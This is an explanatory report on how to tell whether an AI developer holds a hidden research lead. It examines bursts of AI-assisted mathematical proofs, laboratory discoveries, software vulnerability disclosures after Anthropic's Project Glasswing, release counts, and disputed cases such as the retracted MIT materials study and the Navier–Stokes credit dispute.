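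In the 20 months to August 2025, before AI had solved many of the problems, Bloom changed 111 of them from open to solved, which gives a baseline of about 5.6 a month. Some of these had been solved years earlier without his knowing. Early claims about AI also included problems that had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved Problem 333, and a few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its AI on 700 problems marked as open and reported in January 2026 that nine of its 13 apparent successes were old solutions it had found and four were problems it had solved.

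In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rate had risen from 0.6% to 2.5%, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. But the May team tried only problems that someone had already translated into formal logic. Those may be easier to state precisely and to solve, in which case the two rates do not show how much the AI improved.

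Selection by difficulty can also make an AI look worse than it is. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 easier open problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 800 harder ones. On its first pass it solves about 108 of the 1,000, or 10.8%. With the same chances, it solves about 58 of the remaining 892 on a second pass, or 6.5%, and about 4% of what is left on a third. The AI is just as capable on each pass, but a smaller share of the remaining problems are easy. A steady success rate on a shrinking list is therefore a sign of improvement. A company that tried only the 200 easier problems could announce a 50% success rate with the same AI.

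According to Leech and colleagues, the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is at least 18% of the list, about twice the success rate for all 4,000 attempts, even though important problems ought to be harder. OpenAI may have spent more effort on these problems, or an AI may find famous problems easier because people have written so much about them. Outsiders would need to see the failed attempts to decide between these explanations.

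A burst of solutions on a public list can also come from people outside the leading companies. Until May, most of the AI-assisted solutions to Erdős's problems came from students and hobbyists using publicly available chatbots, which surprised Bloom. The rise in solved problems was therefore not evidence of a secret model. The share of solutions that come from AI will also rise as people stop working on the problems, even if AI gets no better. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of them, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it.

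The fairest comparison has several companies try the same new problems at the same time. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas from their current research for AI to prove. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, while a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, according to Liu. Ten problems are too few to separate the two, and OpenAI called its entry "a fast sprint". Even so, this small test is better evidence of the gap between the companies than hundreds of results on problems that only one of them attempted. Larger tests of this kind, with problems the companies have not seen and a rule about how many attempts they may submit, would be a better measure of a lead in mathematics.

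### Discoveries that need a laboratory

An AI that can solve hundreds of mathematical problems might also have hundreds of good ideas in biology or chemistry, but someone has to test them. Two well-documented cases from 2025 show how much of the research time goes to testing.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how a family of genetic parasites spreads between species of bacteria. Before they published the answer, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days, its top suggestion matched their answer. The parasites pick up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. The team described the comparison in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025). They had given the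 AI an earlier paper of theirs that contained part of the answer. The AI did none of the experiments, so without the team's results nobody would have known that its suggestion was right.

The other case is enterololin, an antibiotic that kills a narrow group of gut bacteria and spares most others. Jon Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University found it by testing about 10,000 compounds on bacteria, then used an AI model called DiffDock to predict how it worked. Within minutes, the model predicted that the drug attaches to a group of proteins that bacteria use to build their outer membrane. The laboratory confirmed this by studying resistant bacteria and measuring gene activity. Stokes estimates that working out how the drug works took about six months, compared with up to two years by the usual route, but nearly all of that time went on physical work that a faster model would not have shortened.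 DiffDock is also freely available, so the discovery doesn't indicate that the laboratory had better AI than anyone else.

In mathematics, OpenAI could tolerate failing on more than 90% of its attempts because each one cost hundreds of dollars and took a few hours. A laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year would get about two discoveries from the same 9.3% success rate. To get 372, it would need to run 4,000 experimental projects. If each took six months, finishing them all within a year would mean running 2,000 at a time, with the staff, equipment and materials to match. Better AI could reduce the number of projects needed by raising the success rate. Even so, a company would have to build or hire an enormous amount of laboratory capacity before it could publish hundreds of confirmed laboratory discoveries in a single year, and that would be hard to hide.

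## Read software flaw reports and product launches

Reports of software flaws can reveal better AI much sooner than patents or medicines do, because finding a flaw takes computing rather than a laboratory, and the program's maker can often repair it within weeks. These reports rose sharply in 2026 after Anthropic let selected organisations use a model that it had withheld from the public. Product launches are easier to notice but harder to count, and so far AI has increased them much less than the amount of code people write.

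### From discovery to CVE record

A software flaw usually becomes public in five steps:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainer, meaning the company or volunteers responsible for the software.
2. The maintainer checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is and writes a repair, called a patch.
3. An authorised organisation reserves an identifier for the flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Many large software makers can do this for their own products.
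4. The maintainer releases the patch, and the authorised organisation publishes a CVE record, which is the flaw's entry in the catalogue.
5. The finder or the maintainer publishes the technical details, ideally after most users have installed the patch.

By convention, finders disclose a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Disclosure therefore usually lags discovery by a few months at most, unless the finder waits before reporting the flaw.

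The catalogue is voluntary and covers only flaws that someone has made public, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). If a software maker can't assign an identifier and won't request one, the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit that assigns identifiers as a last resort. But a maintainer can fix a flaw without creating a record, so a missing record is weak evidence that nobody found a flaw.

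### The Firefox flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar AI. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also tried an early version of the model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with the model. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, about a twelfth as many.

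The new model was only partly responsible for the results. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers had also become much better at directing AI models and filtering out their mistakes. After the first search, they built a system that writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and they later ran Mythos Preview in it. A fair comparison would run both models in the same system on the same code. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the flaws, leaving fewer for Mythos Preview to find.

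Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws across its April releases, compared with 20–30 a month in 2025. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. A burst like this uses up a stock of old flaws, so the number of repairs could fall later even if the AI keeps improving. Mozilla also reported that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. The AI's advantage was in speed and cost, which let Mozilla repair many more flaws in a month.

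#### Why 271 repairs produced so few CVE records

The Firefox 150 advisory from Mozilla (2026) lists 43 CVE records. Three of them credit Anthropic researchers using Claude, but those cover flaws that the researchers had reported separately, a couple of months earlier. Mozilla put the flaws that its own staff had found, including the 271, into three grouped records:

| Grouped record | Flaws it covers |
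|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The total exceeds 271 because Mozilla's staff also found flaws with other AI models and with older methods. The grouped records credit the staff and don't mention Claude. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) said that only three of the 271 flaws "warranted CVEs", probably because its authors counted only the records that name Claude.

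The advisory listed 43 records, but it would have listed 356 if Mozilla had given each flaw its own. Some browser makers create no records for flaws they find themselves. Companies' CVE counts therefore depend on how they record flaws as well as how many they find. Counting repairs avoids this problem where a company publishes the number.

### The rise in serious CVE records

The research group Epoch AI looked for a wider effect by counting software flaw records from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. It chose well-known publishers to avoid poor-quality submissions, and dated each record by its publication rather than the flaw's discovery. It counted only flaws rated "high" or "critical", which score at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It used the publisher's score where there was one and a third party's otherwise.

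Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reported about 1,500 of these records in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. Late changes to severity scores had raised the earlier peak from about 440 to 490, so Epoch AI now described June as only a little over three times that peak. July was about five times the peak.

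Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also gives monthly totals for every organisation that publishes CVE records. The "serious" column below is the sum of its high and critical categories.

| Month | Serious CVE records | All CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 4,275 |
| February | 1,905 | 4,417 |
| March | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April | 2,561 | 5,649 |
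| May | 3,247 | 6,824 |
| June | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| July | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| August | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| September | 7,748 | 14,922 |
| October | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November | 7,995 | 17,223 |

The number of serious records in October was about five times the 2025 average. The small fall in November may disappear, because nearly 1,500 of that month's records had no severity score yet. The year's total passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025.

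The jump easily passes the burst test. It already did in March, before the public knew about Mythos Preview, when the figure was about five standard deviations above the 2025 average. Anthropic had been scanning open-source software with an early version of the model since February, which could explain part of the March rise. But Mozilla was also finding serious flaws with models that anyone could use, and its repairs had already reached 60–70 a month in February and March. An observer who noticed the March figure would have had good reason to suspect that AI had become better at finding flaws, but not that a secret model existed.

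Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* is more sceptical about the effect of AI. It found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific publishers had clearly sped up in the previous 18 months, and that growth in CVE records had already quickened in October 2022. It also objected to choosing a set of publishers, adding up their records and calling the result an AI spike. That is a fair objection to relying on Epoch's group of 21, whose records of serious flaws in July were about five times their highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement. For all publishers, the figure was about 1.9 times. Even so, growth at the pre-2026 rate could not have quadrupled the monthly total of all CVE records in ten months.

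Part of the rise could still come from more people looking for flaws once they heard what AI could do, as Epoch notes. Changes in publishing rules can also raise the count. After the Linux project gained the right to assign its own identifiers in February 2024, it began creating records for thousands of older fixes.

The records are much weaker evidence of a lead for Anthropic. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. It is easier to find a flaw that is already known, but the result is still a reason to doubt that only Mythos Preview could have found those flaws. VulnCheck, another security company, searched the catalogue in April and found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only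 one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing.

### What Anthropic found and what became public

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The middle column below comes from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) updated on 22 May, and the right-hand column from its Glasswing report of the same day.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | All flaws | High or critical only |
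|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the model found | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had reviewed | 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,726 | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | – | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Repaired | 97 | 75 |
| Repaired, with a public advisory | 88 | 65 |

A row can include items that are not in the row above it. Of the 1,596 reports, 1,129 went to maintainers who had asked for unreviewed findings, and those may include false alarms. The last row includes both CVE records and advisories on the software platform GitHub.

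If the other serious candidates are as reliable as the ones people had reviewed, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The public could read about 65 of them, or one in 60. Organisations in Project Glasswing had separately found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Publishers worldwide added about 5,800 serious CVE records in April and May together, a quick rise but still far fewer than the flaws one model's users had found.

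Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of repairs. It was still early in the 90-day window, the company had probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without a public advisory, and the people who handle flaw reports were already overloaded. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

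By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs, so the repaired share had doubled from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only 39% of that batch. The 90 days had passed for those flaws, so time alone can't explain why so many had no known repair. Unnoticed repairs may explain part of the gap, and some of the reports were duplicates. Only 230 of the findings' identifiers were CVE records, about 0.2% of the year's total.

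Outside checks suggest that the figures are approximate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's list of findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the list marked only 202 findings as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Scaling down the 6,202 candidates by the same ratio gives about 3,500 serious flaws. That is close to Anthropic's estimate, so the gap between discoveries and public records remains after this correction.

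For each finding that is still private, Anthropic's list includes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same code. The list had 7,349 entries in November. A company that updates such a list promptly can prove that it had a discovery by a certain date without revealing what it was. But Anthropic had updated its list only twice by the time Garrity examined it, and the dates on the entries come from the company's own records. An entry therefore proves only that the finding existed when the list appeared online.

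### Flaws that nobody reports

The 2026 spike appeared because Anthropic chose to share its model with defenders and report what it found, and the defenders chose to publish their repairs. An intelligence agency with the same model could have found the same flaws and kept them for spying. Its disclosure share would have been zero, so it would have added no CVE records. An ordinary number of records is therefore no evidence against a lead held by an actor that wants to use flaws rather than repair them.

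Private flaws can still become public. Someone else may find and repair them, as happened with 18 of Anthropic's findings before the company had reported them, or a victim may detect an attack that uses one. A surge in zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, could therefore be a sign of a private stock of flaws.

There was no such surge in the first eight months of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributed the growth in attacks mainly to flaws that were already public, rather than to many new zero-days. This is modest evidence that nobody was carelessly using a large private stock of flaws. It can't rule out a careful owner who used a few against a few targets or was saving them for later.

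### Product launches

Companies rarily hide product launches because they want customers to know about them, but it is hard to decide what to count. One company may launch a phone in three sizes and call it three products, while another calls it one. No official register of launches exists, and the launch date is ambiguous when a product goes through a private trial, a public preview and a full release. A count also doesn't measure how much each launch contains. Firefox 148 and Firefox 150 each count as one release, but Firefox 150 included at least twelve times as many fixes for flaws found with Claude.

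#### How much AI has raised software releases

Software should be the most favourable case, because AI already writes code well and a release needs no factory. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used between 2022 and 2026.

The economists could not assign the tools at random, so they matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today are using it privately. They compared how the two developers' activity changed. The pairs had followed similar trends before the new users adopted AI, and the economists ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Even so, a developer might start using AI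 because a busy project is about to begin, which would make the tools look more effective than they are.

The figures below are for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | With AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Sets of saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
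| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

**[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

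θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. Doubling the code then raises that output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, the slow part limits the overall gain, so large further gains would require AI to do more of the reviewing too.

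A 30% rise in releases is too small to identify a single company. A company that normally makes ten releases a year would make 13, but the threshold for a one-in-a-thousand year under the Poisson model is 22. A company whose AI could also review and approve code might reach that threshold, but so might one that started to release smaller updates more often.

The economists also examined four sources of software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, mildly at Google Play and hardly at all at SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them did not attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the study can't distinguish between these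 explanations. It also doesn't cover the software that companies build for their own use, where an AI company might well apply its best models first.

#### What to measure instead

Performance is more informative than the number of launches, provided that independent testers measure it on a scale that existed before the product did. Suppose the best batteries on sale have stored 5% more energy per kilogram each year, and a company launches one that stores 40% more than the previous best. That is about seven years of normal progress, but it would add only one to a count of launches. The observer can then time how long rivals take to match the battery, which measures a lead more directly than any count.

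Price can reveal an improvement that performance tests miss. If AI finds a cheaper way to make an ordinary battery, the battery may perform the same as before. But a rich company with weak research might also cut prices by selling at a loss to win customers. The observer should therefore check the company's published accounts for its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. If the company halves its price and its margin holds steady, it has probably found a cheaper method or supplier, whereas a collapse in the margin probably means it is subsidizing the lower price.

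Sales and usage help check a product's quality because customers notice faults that tests miss. But they also depend on advertising and how many customers the company already has, so a large company's mediocre product can outsell a small company's excellent one. Repeat purchases, returns and repair rates are better guides when a company or its retailers publish them.

All these measures give a minimum estimate of a lead, since a company can sell a product only slightly better than its rivals' and keep the best version for later. For physical goods, they also arrive too late to give early warning, so they are most useful for checking whether an apparent lead has produced something customers value.

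## Check that a burst is real, caused by AI and particular to one actor

Even a burst far too large to be due to chance can mislead. The discoveries may be wrong or already known, something other than AI may have produced them, or rivals may be making just as many. An observer should check for these problems in that order, because the cause of a burst and the comparison with rivals matter only if the discoveries are real and new.

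### Whether the discoveries are real

#### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper describing a randomised trial at a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The scientists chose the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed recipes for materials that might have them. Teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*. If the figures had been genuine, they would have been some of the best evidence that AI can cause a burst.

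Many well-informed people believed them. Two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, championed the work, according to Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. A witness cited it to Congress within weeks, and Nature covered it. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor told people to stop relying on the findings.

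Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing the outcome of its inquiry. Toner-Rodgers told other students that his data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Corning and 3M, two of the few companies that might have fitted the description, told the Journal that they had not run such an experiment or shared data with him.

Two scientists later listed clues that readers could have spotted, one in the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* and the other in *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*:

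- Hardly any American company employs a thousand people to discover materials, and this one's scientists supposedly worked on everything from metal alloys to biomaterials.
- The trial began years before its only author started his doctorate. The company would have had to run a huge experiment and then give the data to a student instead of publishing the results itself.
- Almost every measure improved, and almost every improvement was statistically significant. Real trials of something this complicated usually produce some ambiguous results.
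- The paper compared the structures of very different materials using a method that specialists find difficult, with almost no detail on how its author had done it.

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised the alarm when he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also argued that a company with such valuable software "should be boasting about it". That argument is risky for anyone looking for an AI research lead, because a company with a real lead might prefer to say nothing about it.

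Early drafts of the paper contained better evidence that something was wrong. The number of teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 five months later, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Researchers do drop some data as they clean it, but they rarely drop nearly half the teams in a finished experiment. Outsiders had not seen the drafts, but they could have noticed that the paper didn't name the company, so nobody could check whether its patents had risen by 39%. Now that the paper has been discredited, it is as unclear whether AI helps materials scientists as it was before November 2024.

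#### Crystals that nobody had made

A burst can also shrink when experts examine the items in it. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, but these were predictions. GNoME estimates whether a crystal would be stable, meaning it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. The 2.2 million passed this test when compared with already known crystals. About 380,000 (17%) still passed when DeepMind also compared the new crystals with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

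In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a critique of DeepMind's announcement in Chemistry of Materials. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary use. They thought the method was promising but needed more input from people who know how to make crystals. The announcement was therefore good evidence that DeepMind could predict stability on an enormous scale, but much weaker evidence that it had discovered useful materials.

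When a list is too long to check in full, experts can examine a random sample. If they look at 50 of the 2.2 million crystals and accept five, the best estimate is that 10% of the list, or 220,000 crystals, would pass. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, or about 70,000 to 480,000 crystals. The observer should compare that range with the number of earlier discoveries that meet the same standard.

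#### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Shein (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that the model had found solutions in the existing literature. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and it has since disappeared. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but none of the ten solutions Weil announced was new.

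Genuine results can pass this kind of check quickly. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the same day, verified it with a proof checker called Isabelle. Alpöge had published an explicit formula that anyone could test, whereas readers of the materials study had to trust data from a company they could not identify.

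### Whether AI caused the burst

Real discoveries can multiply for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Each of the usual alternatives has side effects that an observer can look for:

| Possible cause | What should also happen if it explains the burst |
|---|---|
| More funding | Results per dollar stay about the same, and well-funded teams without AI improve too |
| More researchers | Results per researcher stay about the same |
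| A rule change or subsidy | Other applicants under the same rule rise too, and the company's filings elsewhere do not |
| A cleared backlog | Decisions rise, but new applications do not |
| A field that was ready for a breakthrough | Groups that use little or no AI make similar discoveries |

Chinese patent subsidies are an example of the third cause. Several causes can also act at the same time, so it helps to compare groups that had the AI with similar groups that did not.

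Suppose a company gives an AI tool to its battery laboratories in January 2025 but not to its coatings laboratories. Over the next year, discoveries rise from 40 to 100 in batteries and from 50 to 75 in coatings. Coatings discoveries rose by half without the tool, perhaps because the whole company had more money. If battery discoveries would also have risen by half without it, they would have reached 60, so the tool accounts for 40 of the 60 additional discoveries. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

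The estimate depends on the assumption that discoveries in both groups would have grown equally without the tool. The company may have moved its best chemists from coatings to batteries, which would make the tool look better than it is. People in coatings may also have secretly used public chatbots, which would make it look worse. Introducing the tool to the groups at different times helps with the first problem. If coatings gets the tool in January 2026 and its discoveries then jump as well, a general rise in funding is a poor explanation for the jumps, especially if the company chose at random which group got the tool first.

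Outsiders rarely know which teams have access, but companies sometimes reveal it. An observer could compare how many software flaws the first members of Project Glasswing repaired between April and June 2026, when they had Claude Mythos Preview, with how many the later members repaired without it. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic did not choose the first group at random, but both groups would have heard the same news about AI and faced the same rules on publishing flaws.

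The effect of money is harder to separate from the effect of AI, because AI costs money to run. A company that spends ten times as much on computing as its rivals may solve more problems with the same model. That still counts as an AI research lead, but a rich rival could catch up as soon as it got enough chips.

A single famous discovery offers no such comparison. Hours after Alpöge announced his Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, according to Williams. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still going through it. Claude's role looks less important if Masullo's proof is correct, because the problem had then come within human reach and Claude mainly affected who finished first. But even a correct human proof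 could not explain hundreds of solutions in a few weeks, so a rise in the rate of discovery is better evidence of AI's effect than any one result.

### Whether one actor is ahead

Even a burst that AI clearly caused may not be particular to one company, because rivals may be using the same model. This can also be true when only one company has the model. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with a model that nobody else had, but other people were already close to the same result.

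#### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. Versions A and B of its official problem ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, while versions C and D ask for an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

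OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its AI found a blow-up. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to find a blow-up in these equations without an outside force.

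OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof of versions C and D. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their work would equal about a century of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

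The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth outside force, which does not solve a prize problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force |
| 22 August | They have a proof that Lean accepts |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts its agents |
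| 5 September | The agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force |
| 6 September | OpenAI contacts the pair |
| 7 September, just before midnight | The pair publish their Euler result |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes result about 12 hours later |
| 20 November | The pair publish a Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force |

#### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's speed had something to do with his own work. He and Alpöge were using an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, and he knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. He had also been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. In the statement quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them and did not get an answer. He also alleges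 that Bubeck pushed for Alpöge to be taken off the paper because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI says it offered the pair a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that would have recognised their priority. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their unpublished work. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next day OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the breakthrough in August but not the earlier drafts, as the pair had been working for most of a year.

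OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, but this is weak evidence of copying. The official problem allows a force, and OpenAI assigned every official version to some of its agents. Those agents could also search a stored copy of the internet for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The Euler result is harder to explain by copying, because OpenAI's agents solved the version without a force and the pair had solved only the version with one. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

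Some conclusions about a research lead hold however the dispute is settled. Both teams built on the same human ideas, so neither AI started from nothing. The rumour helped OpenAI, if only by suggesting that AI could now solve problems of this size. The pair's work is hard to credit to one company because they used Claude and OpenAI's models together.

Another group was also close. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed to an independent paper on the Euler equations by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar. They had trained a neural network to find a promising candidate for a blow-up without an outside force, but had not yet proved that it leads to one. Apart from that network, they used AI for little more than searching the literature and writing Lean. Their paper suggests that the Euler problem was becoming easier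 for everyone, which makes OpenAI's result less surprising and the company's lead probably smaller.

#### How quickly rivals caught up

Replication lag is the time rivals need to match a published result or the capability behind it. For the Navier–Stokes result it was at most 73 days, the time from OpenAI's publication to the pair's proof on 20 November. Their proof is stronger than OpenAI's because it needs no outside force, and Scientific American reports that many experts had this version of the problem in mind all along. The pair might have matched OpenAI's weaker result sooner.

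The lag usually understates the original lead, because publication helps rivals. It tells them that the problem can be solved, which answer to aim for and often which method works, and their own AI can read the proof. Suppose a company keeps a discovery for d months before publishing it, and a rival matches it R months after publication. If the publication made the rival's remaining work h times faster, the rival would have needed h × R months without it. The original lead was therefore:

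**original lead = d + h × R**

If d is 2, R is 3 and h is 4, the company was 14 months ahead, although outsiders saw its rival catch up in three months. Nobody can observe h directly, but the methods used in the two proofs give some evidence about it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the pair's November proof follows one of the routes that experts expected. The pair built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that it could be turned into an exact one. OpenAI's proof relies on the outside force, so it probably gave them little direct help, and h may be close to 1. OpenAI held its proof for only three days, so its lead would be about two and a half months if h is 1, and nearly ten months if h is 4.

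Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can set off an enormous AI effort to solve it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas in response. That secrecy would lengthen disclosure lags and leave outsiders with less to measure.

Sometimes the lag makes a lead look longer than it was. A rival may be able to match a result at once but see no reason to repeat it, or it may have the result already and take weeks to write it up. Several examples are therefore better than one:

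| OpenAI's result | What a rival's AI helped to find next | Time between publications |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, 20 May | A slightly weaker disproof | Days |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, 8 September | Navier–Stokes without one | 73 days |
| Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, 6 October | Proof of the whole hypothesis | 45 days |

All three gaps are under three months, so OpenAI probably led Anthropic by months rather than years on problems like these. But the table includes only results that somebody matched or improved on, and averaging only those results makes rivals look faster than they are. Suppose rivals match three results after 10, 20 and 30 days, and two others remain unmatched after 100 days. The median lag is 20 days for the three matched results but 30 days for all five.

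#### Anthropic and Google over the same months

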